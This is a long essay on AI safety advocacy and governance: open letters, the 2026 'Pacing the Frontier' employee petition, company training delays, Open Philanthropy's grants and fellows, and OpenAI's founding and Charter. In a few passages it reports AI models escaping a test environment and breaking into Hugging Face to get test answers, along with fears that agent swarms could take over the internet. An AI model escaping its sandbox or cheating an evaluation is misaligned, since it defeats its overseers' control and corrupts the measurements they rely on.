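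Signatories have usually replied that they mean what they sign. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the employees' letter of 2026, faced the same charge. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) wrote that he signed because he agreed with the text and that he believed every signatory he knew was sincere. He suspected that some critics preferred to look for hidden motives because the alternative was disturbing. His testimony is some evidence of sincerity, but only for the people he knows. Sincerity also doesn't fully answer the objection, since an honest warning can sell a product as well as a cynical one can. Whether companies give up anything they value is more informative.

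FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again, alongside the Republican strategist Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan. One OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, signed, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not.

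A poll released with the statement found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence shouldn't be developed until it was provably safe and controllable, while 5% wanted it as fast as possible. The wording makes agreement easy, because few people will say they want unsafe AI, but the small share in favour of speed suggests that politicians who backed limits would face little public resistance. In March 2026 FLI repeated the demand within a broader *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which more than a million people had signed by September, but no government has adopted the ban.

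### The employees' letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026 the companies' own staff were alarmed. Anthropic had disclosed in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code, and had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as the first such call by a leading laboratory. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

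A week later, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that development could then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development.

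The laboratory employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they did not want a pause now but wanted the option of one later, with a third party involved.

They turned to government because the companies faced a prisoner's dilemma, like the two programs in MIRI's example that had to cooperate or defect. Each company gains by racing whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down. A binding agreement with inspections would solve this, but competing firms that agree among themselves to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, mentioned that difficulty.

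The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count of signatories by company from the evening of the first day.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Only about 4% of the staff at these companies had signed, and half of the names in the table came from Anthropic. But many senior people had signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Musk's xAI was missing.

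The employers largely agreed with their employees' petition, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within about a day. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. In its endorsement, OpenAI placed that need "at some point in the future". Both companies could support the request without changing their plans, because it was the government that had to act.

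Nate Soares of MIRI thought the drafters had softened the text too much. He argued that if some engineers put a bridge's chance of collapse at 2 to 20% and others put it above 90%, the authorities would close the bridge, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the replacement of humanity, so readers and signatories might interpret it differently. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, saying a blunter text would have lost important signatures.

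Some politicians responded. On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, declared his support and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). A month later the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI published their own letter, hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). The employees had asked government to help the companies coordinate, but these lawmakers asked the companies themselves to start working together to remove the risk of catastrophe.

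### The companies' own calls to slow down

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter he had signed and argued that companies should already be slowing their progress. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown a swarm of agents pursuing targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposed three steps:

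1. Companies give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

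Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Altman replied the same day that independent evaluators were a great idea and that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Hassabis also supported him and linked the essay to his own plan for an industry body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

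OpenAI's promise on evaluators is unusually easy to trace, because Altman publicly tied it to Amodei's. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the large AI companies, later encouraged similar steps. By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But evaluators can't verify much if the company chooses what they see, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the laboratories have not granted the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

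OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). For a time, a leading developer was doing what FLI had wanted in 2023. The letters are unlikely to be the main cause, since OpenAI's own agents had just broken into other organisations' computers. Altman had already said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause some training in July.

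Anthropic followed on 30 November, when it disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, when a model learns its basic abilities from large amounts of data. Amodei attributed the delay to the need for better alignment and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and not to any incident. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow, although smaller-scale research continued, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*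 (UA.News, 2026).

Six weeks is a real concession if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But FLI had asked all the major developers for six months with verification, and Anthropic delayed one training run by about a quarter of that time, on a schedule that only it could see. A commentator in the newsletter Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. He does believe the date moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. He also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn, and that its shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay. A stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it also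 gives no sign that they thought it would do the company much harm.

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Pachocki conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not explain what role government would have or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

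Amodei (2026) was more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would restrict both self-improvement and the overall pace of progress. Companies would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would favour it over competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies that capture a regulator usually do so slowly and out of public view, while AI companies are arguing for rules in front of a wary public. The waiting period would also apply to Anthropic, though a rule that burdens every company can still hurt smaller rivals more.

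The US government had taken some steps towards the international effort that the employees requested in July. It arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. Governments can use a hotline to warn each other about accidents, but it can't slow anyone's training or verify that a rival has slowed down. In September, President Trump had been sceptical of calls for a slowdown, and at the end of November Amodei was still describing his plan for a federal law as an early outline.

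## Open Philanthropy's grants and the fellows in Washington

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded several of the institutes and letter-writers. It supported MIRI and FHI and shared the cost of FLI's first research grants. It also gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million some months before the centre published its one-sentence statement on extinction, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

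Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement started by philosophy students at Oxford and Cambridge to work out where money and careers do the most good. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, the hosts of the philosophy podcast Overthink mention one of the movement's early arguments, that deworming medicine in Kenya does more for children's education than money spent on schools. The same kind of calculation can favour work to prevent extinction. If future generations count as much as people alive now, even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction may be worth more than a guaranteed benefit today.

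### Reasons for spending early

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky judged the cause by the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every subject: importance (how much was at stake), neglectedness (how little others were doing) and tractability (whether more work would help).

Karnofsky's argument that the problem was important rested on his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He called that estimate moderately robust, but would assert only a 1% chance with high confidence. A problem with a 10% chance of arising has to be ten times as serious as a certain one to deserve the same money, and a problem with a 1% chance has to be a hundred times as serious. He thought the stakes were high enough because a powerful technology in the wrong hands could do nearly limitless damage. He also worried that a capable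 system might pursue the wrong goal and cause an accident. He thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely because he expected people to take precautions, but the people he consulted disagreed widely about this.

He gave lower priority to job losses and inequality because he expected them to develop gradually, so that society could respond, and because other people were already working on them. Critics later made this choice one of their main complaints against the organisation.

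It was easier to show that the cause was neglected. Apart from Musk, who was putting his time and money into OpenAI, Karnofsky knew of no private funder on a similar scale.

Tractability had long been his greatest doubt, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work on it could easily be futile. He answered that researchers had by then described technical problems they could start on at once, and that fields grow slowly, so a donor who wants experts in 20 years has to start paying for them now. He proposed what he called "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and similar programmes for people who would understand both machine learning and its dangers. Even if their early research led nowhere, they would still be available when needed. That makes the plan attractive to a patient donor, but it is hard to evaluate because training more people doesn't show that the danger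 has shrunk.

Karnofsky also thought the programme could do harm. He believed regulating the AI of 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it would slow useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He thought publicity about the danger had already contributed to inaccurate press coverage. Anyone Open Philanthropy paid to study misuse would have a reason to draw attention to it, which could lead to premature rules and turn AI researchers against the subject. He was still willing to fund policy analysts, even if they only argued against regulation for the foreseeable future.

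He also worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruists around him were an echo chamber. To check, his team asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not know well, and got 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few prominent researchers it suspected were sceptical declined to talk, so those it spoke to were probably less sceptical than the field as a whole.

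### A seat on OpenAI's board, then think tanks

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, spread over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) described the grant as the start of a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was aimed at advancing the state of the art.

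The blogger Ben Hoffman criticised the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). A reader replied that Open Philanthropy may have had more money for AI than any other organisation could absorb. Hoffman answered by quoting Open Philanthropy's own explanation that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership, not from what OpenAI did with the money.

When Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI listed four remaining members, including Karnofsky. Few donors get that much access to a laboratory, but boards meet in private, so it is hard to tell whether he changed any decision. OpenAI later became a company with commercial investors and its own lobbying operation.

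From 2019 much larger sums went to Washington. Open Philanthropy paid Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank meant to give officials nonpartisan technical advice. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence services' research agency. He later advised the Biden White House on technology and national security, then became head of the RAND Corporation, a prominent think tank. The figures for the largest grants in the table come from Politico, and the last figure is from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025).

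| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launching the centre, over five years |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Expansion, and running costs through 2025 |
| 2022 | Horizon fellowships | almost $3 million | Salaries of the first fellows |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Research on biological threats |
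| 2023 | Horizon Institute | $11.8 million | Support from Good Ventures |

These grants add up to about $127 million, more than four times what OpenAI received. Only some of the money paid for work on strong AI, since CSET studies many technologies and the larger RAND grant was for biosecurity. After the second grant in the table, CSET put its total funding at over $100 million, so nearly all of it had come from Open Philanthropy. Other donors gave far less. In *Georgetown University* (2022), the Hewlett Foundation reported a $3 million grant for CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, and it gave CSET another $275,000 in 2024.

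The recipients also shared staff. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, had worked at CSET, as had Horizon's senior director for programmes. Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. A person could leave a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy for a White House job, then join another think tank it funded.

### How a fellow could affect a bill

Horizon pays people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022, and Horizon's staff at first ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay fellows' salaries, so an office that can't afford an AI specialist gets one at no cost.

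Suppose a senator wants to introduce a bill on AI, and her only technology aide also handles telecoms and privacy. She asks a fellow for a briefing. The fellow trained in biosecurity, so he writes four pages on engineered viruses and one paragraph on biased hiring software. He focuses on what he knows best and considers most serious, without anyone telling him to. The same concerns presumably drew him to the fellowship. He then suggests experts for the senator to meet, several from think tanks where he has friends.

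The senator decides that developers of the most powerful models should need a licence. The fellow writes an outline, and the Senate's lawyers turn it into statutory language. The lawyers can make a definition precise, but the office has to tell them which models it should cover. Depending on where the cut-off is set, it might cover five companies or fifty, and the fellow may be the only person in the office who can tell which. He explains the definition to other senators' aides when they ask. If the office hires him after the fellowship, he can also advise on amendments.

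His superiors can overrule him at any of these points. The senator's chief of staff may reject the briefing, or a company may persuade her that the cut-off is too low. A fellow therefore has more influence over technical details on which the office has no firm view than over choices that voters and party leaders notice.

### What the reporters showed

Politico found that in the autumn of 2023, Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. It also found that Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI showed at least two fellows in the room. Open Philanthropy had written on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation".

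Politico also reported that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills, but it did not produce a memo, draft or amendment by a fellow to prove it. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the office's fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on carrying out a law to support chip-making and research, and the committee then hired the fellow full-time. Offices have a reason to play down a fellow's role, but their accounts are specific enough to show that the placements differed a good deal.

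A clearer case came in April 2023, when Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and effective altruist, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of another policy network. He claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email, said the draft was unfinished, and denied that Open Philanthropy's money had affected its recommendations. That September Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences.

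Alstott's proposal came first, and he says it reached congressional staff, though there is no evidence that it reached those two senators. They could also have got the idea from Altman, who had urged Congress to license developers in testimony that attracted far more attention than Alstott's unpublished memo. Congress has not enacted the framework. Alstott's evidence to a Senate panel did get the attention of Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, who said that it and other testimony underscored "the fright that exists in my soul".

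In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI policy. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, notes that the roadmap made headlines for its focus on innovation, but sees its section on safeguarding against AI risks as a sign of the safety community's influence. If the fellows had captured the agenda of these offices, the roadmap would probably have given their concerns more prominence.

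Two years later, the Washington Examiner looked at export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. Horizon itself had published profiles of two fellows who worked on the controls. One supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay on in government. These profiles are the best evidence that fellows did substantive work on a subject effective altruists care about, but they don't identify any rule that would have been different without that work.

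The newspaper also noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senators later added the act to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act. Banks may well have introduced the same bill without a fellow, because Republicans who distrust China had strong reasons of their own to want such a bill.

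Matheny made the boldest claim of influence. At an internal RAND meeting in October 2023, he said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action that he expected from the White House the following week. He had worked in that White House and probably knew how officials had used the research. But he was also telling his own staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could mean anything from officials reading a briefing to copying a paragraph. His claim was also about RAND, an established think tank whose analysts could brief the administration without help from a fellow in Congress.

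### The study of a community's habits

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied the same network to learn how people come to hold its beliefs and pass them on. Their paper, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding which claims to trust.

They began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a charity that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had set up to support effective altruist causes. From there they examined four kinds of activity:

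- **Online community-building:** people discuss research on web forums, often without peer review, and career advisers such as 80,000 Hours direct them to jobs at AI companies and in government.
- **Forecasting:** participants estimate when strong AI will arrive and how likely it is to be disastrous.
- **Safety research:** they write papers on problems such as alignment.
- **Prize competitions:** funders offer money for work on questions they choose.

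Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and others with overlapping interests had merged into one community whose activities reinforced each other. For example, an alarming forecast may persuade a student to seek careers advice that leads to a job in a laboratory, where they write papers that the forums discuss. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, the community remains part of the public debate about AI even when one institution closes.

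Money also drew in people who did not share the beliefs. Ahmed, interviewed by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, described computer science professors who used FTX grants to buy time off from teaching. They treated the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into its purpose. She also reported that forum users had advised each other to play down ties to effective altruism. She thinks researchers should disclose funding linked to effective altruism much as they would disclose money from a tobacco company.

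The study is better evidence of how the community recruits than of whether it is right or influential. The researchers studied the movement during a funding boom and did not examine other communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more insular than, say, research on algorithmic bias, whose members also share conferences and funders. Ahmed has strong views, including that politicians waste time on speculative dangers. She takes the community's growth after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 as evidence of how well it recruits, but ChatGPT's release that month explains the growth at least as well.

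*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot review of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Ten papers, all scored by one person, are too few to measure the problem, though they suggest that researchers in the field are candid about their doubts and seldom have outsiders check their results.

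### One donor's priorities

Critics of the fellowships worried more about what Congress would neglect than about any single bill. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would distract legislators from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote a White House blueprint for an AI bill of rights, thought that Congress might make only one attempt to regulate AI before it lost interest. On that view, attention to hypothetical catastrophes would leave less time to help people whom software is already harming. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss both, which is true but doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's concern about Congress's limited time.

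Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society made a similar complaint to Hendrix and said, without giving a source, that effective altruist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Good Ventures' gift to Horizon in 2023 makes a figure of that size conceivable, but Horizon also places people in agencies and think tanks, so the amount for congressional fellowships alone was probably smaller.

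Other critics objected to the funder's ties to AI companies. In 2016, the year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. By 2023 one of Open Philanthropy's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board, Matheny was a trustee of the company, and Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers stand to gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was paying the fellows.

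Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called it "misguided" to suspect the group of financial motives. OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted different rules, so a network working for both would have had trouble deciding what to ask for. Altman favoured licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them in June 2023 because they looked like "picking winners".

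Licensing might still help the leading companies, regardless of intent. Raji argued that it would entrench the few firms able to cope with it. Levine replied that rules for frontier models burden the richest companies and leave start-ups alone. Both can be right. A small firm pays nothing while it stays below the threshold, but if it later tries to build a frontier model, it has to meet the cost of a licence with far less money than OpenAI has.

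Horizon's defenders say that its fellows supply expertise that Congress has not provided for itself. Zwetsloot said he hoped such programmes would one day be "no longer necessary" because government offices would have their own experts, who could also stand up to corporate lobbyists. Older programmes, including TechCongress and one run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, place fellows in the same way. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what each fellow does. By then it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments or against burdensome regulation.

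Horizon and Open Philanthropy both deny that they screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. In the same document, it promised ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. The fellowship probably attracted people who were already worried about such risks without needing to screen out others.

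Ahmed also criticises the community's narrow expertise. She told the hosts of Overthink that most of the people she and her colleagues encountered came from a few disciplines, including computer science, mathematics, physics and some philosophy. Fellows with that background can tell a senator how a model works, but they may know much less about how a welfare office or a police force will use it. Their defenders could fairly answer that Congress was short of technical staff in particular, and that congressional offices can more easily find advisers on policing or welfare.

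### More money, and its political cost

Coefficient Giving still believes in building the field. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a staff member calls such work "extremely impactful" and names grantees including 80,000 Hours, the training programmes MATS and BlueDot Impact, and university groups. The author helps make these grants, so this is an insider's judgement. But one of Karnofsky's original reasons, the field's neglect, has weakened. Ahmed says that 80,000 Hours once recommended AI safety partly because so few people worked on it, and that the field has since attracted so much money that this argument no longer holds.

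The money has also given opponents a target. In *The Flood* (2026), Leicht argues that AI safety advocates in Washington depend on a handful of organisations with similar tactics. He says opponents can easily point to a tight cluster of funders in the style of effective altruism, raise money against it and make politicians wary of siding with it. He thinks they can do this for a fraction of what the cluster spends, and cites the expensive 2026 contest for one New York congressional seat. He also worries that politicians who care about catastrophic risk but disagree with the main groups about privacy or copyright may decide it's safer to say nothing about AI.

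Leicht admits to some bias, since he liked a federal bill that the leading safety groups had attacked. He also takes seriously the argument for concentration, which is that a single coalition can agree on one demand and keep allies such as labour unions and child-safety groups, while a dozen rival groups would find this difficult. He replies that a group needs only enough money to make a politician care about the subject, and that spending beyond that point mostly makes the election more expensive.

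In July 2026 Leicht expected many new donors to appear as the leading laboratories went public and their employees became rich. Anthropic has since gone public. Some of these employees want to keep the most capable models inside the laboratories, some want gradual public release, and others want the government to take over the companies. Their gifts could make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. But the money would come directly from shares in the companies that Congress is trying to regulate, so Stretton's objection would apply even more strongly to these gifts.

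## OpenAI, from nonprofit laboratory to company with a lobby

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. The institutes studied how to make strong AI safe, whereas OpenAI planned to build it. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. The founders thought a laboratory that owed nobody a financial return could do that.

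Musk and Altman co-chaired the new body, and Bengio was one of its advisers. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that technology giants were investing $1 billion. This was a pledge, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Donors eventually gave a small part of the total. In 2024, while fighting a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI disclosed that it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. It also released an email in which Musk urged the founders to announce $1 billion, arguing that a much smaller figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

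OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Openness was meant to protect against concentrated power, since nobody can easily dominate others with a technology that everyone has. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) described the plan as open-sourcing AI to prevent a "superpower takeover". Bostrom pointed out in a 2017 paper that openness could also make the race to strong AI closer, because a developer whose methods are public has no lead that would let it slow down to work on safety.

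The founders had their own doubts about openness. In January 2016, weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it would be fine not to share the science. Musk agreed. The public had received only a hint of this in the launch announcement. According to the copy posted on FLI's website in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), OpenAI wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's own site leaves out "safely".

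### What OpenAI promised in its Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, soon after Musk left the board. Under the first of its four headings, "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harmed humanity or unduly concentrated power. It also said its main fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in someone else's interest, was to humanity. Humanity can't sue, so in practice only the directors and the state attorneys general who supervise charities could hold OpenAI to this.

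Under "long-term safety", OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to adopt that research. Its most unusual promise was to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The parties would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

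The promise is hard to apply. Suppose a rival believes it has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI would have to accept that estimate, agree that the rival was ahead, and judge that the rival had the right values. An organisation that considers itself the most careful developer will rarely reach the last conclusion. The promise also doesn't cover a near tie, and by 2026 the leading American companies were close to one. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition.

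Under the heading "technical leadership", OpenAI set out its main disagreement with the institutes. It held that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to affect how AGI changed society. Under the last heading, "cooperative orientation", it promised to work with other institutions. It still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, a view Sutskever had held privately a little over two years earlier. It also expected to share more work on safety, policy and standards.

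### The argument for being in front

The case for leading AGI development has three premises: somebody will build AGI whatever cautious people do, the leading developer will set the norms others follow, and staying ahead takes a lot of money.

Altman had written to Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. The email later came out in their legal dispute. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and deep learning was giving companies strong commercial reasons to continue. It was therefore reasonable to think that AGI would be developed even without OpenAI. But OpenAI could still make it arrive sooner, and the safety argument of 2014 depended on having enough time to prepare.

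Suppose, for illustration, that AGI carries a 20% chance of catastrophe if a careless company builds it first, and 10% if a careful one does. A careful newcomer that wins half the time lowers the average risk from 20% to 15%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry, and that adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk in both cases, the world would have been safer without it. Nobody knows the real figures, so the premise that AGI is inevitable can't settle whether OpenAI was right to enter the race.

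The premise about money has held up best. A month after the Charter, OpenAI published an analysis showing that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. A charity that had raised well under $200 million could not keep up with Google if that trend continued. But large sums come from investors who expect a return, and the founders had said people should trust OpenAI because it was free from such investors. If leading requires investors, the second and third premises conflict, because the norms that a leader sets will partly reflect what its investors want.

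### Two early attempts to set norms

OpenAI's first attempts to influence other developers were about how research was published. In February 2018, two months before the Charter, 26 researchers from OpenAI, FHI, CSER and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of automated hacking, drone attacks and propaganda, and asked AI researchers to consider assessing risks before publication and sharing some results only with selected people. The contributors from OpenAI included Jack Clark, who ran its policy work, and Dario Amodei.

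A year later OpenAI tried this out on GPT-2, a language model that had learned to predict the next word on about eight million web pages and could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so in February 2019 it released only a version about one-twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Three people who had worked on the 2018 report, Amodei, Clark and its lead author, Miles Brundage, also worked on the GPT-2 announcement.

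OpenAI's delay did not stop others from releasing similar models. In August two graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing time. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model all at once. Several researchers complained that OpenAI was withholding a harmless program to get publicity.

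Other developers did later adopt a related practice. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and sold access over the internet, which let it watch for misuse and cut off customers. Google and Anthropic also kept their main models' weights private, though Meta gave its weights away for several years. In 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint guidelines for deploying language models. This is some evidence that a leader can set norms, but keeping weights private also protects revenue, so rivals would probably have done it without OpenAI's example.

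In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in retrospect. He still valued the episode because it led OpenAI to what he calls iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each before the next arrives.

### The race objection and the founding of Anthropic

Iterative deployment is also OpenAI's answer to its most serious critics, who say the company accelerated the race it warned about in its Charter. They point above all to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which Google's management declared an emergency and hurried out a competitor. Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest investor, put OpenAI's technology into its search engine. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

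In its safety documentation for GPT-4, OpenAI listed racing between AI developers as a concern of particular importance, because it could lower safety standards and bring dangerous systems sooner. OpenAI had asked forecasters what would help, and their suggestions included delaying the release by another six months and publicising it less. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

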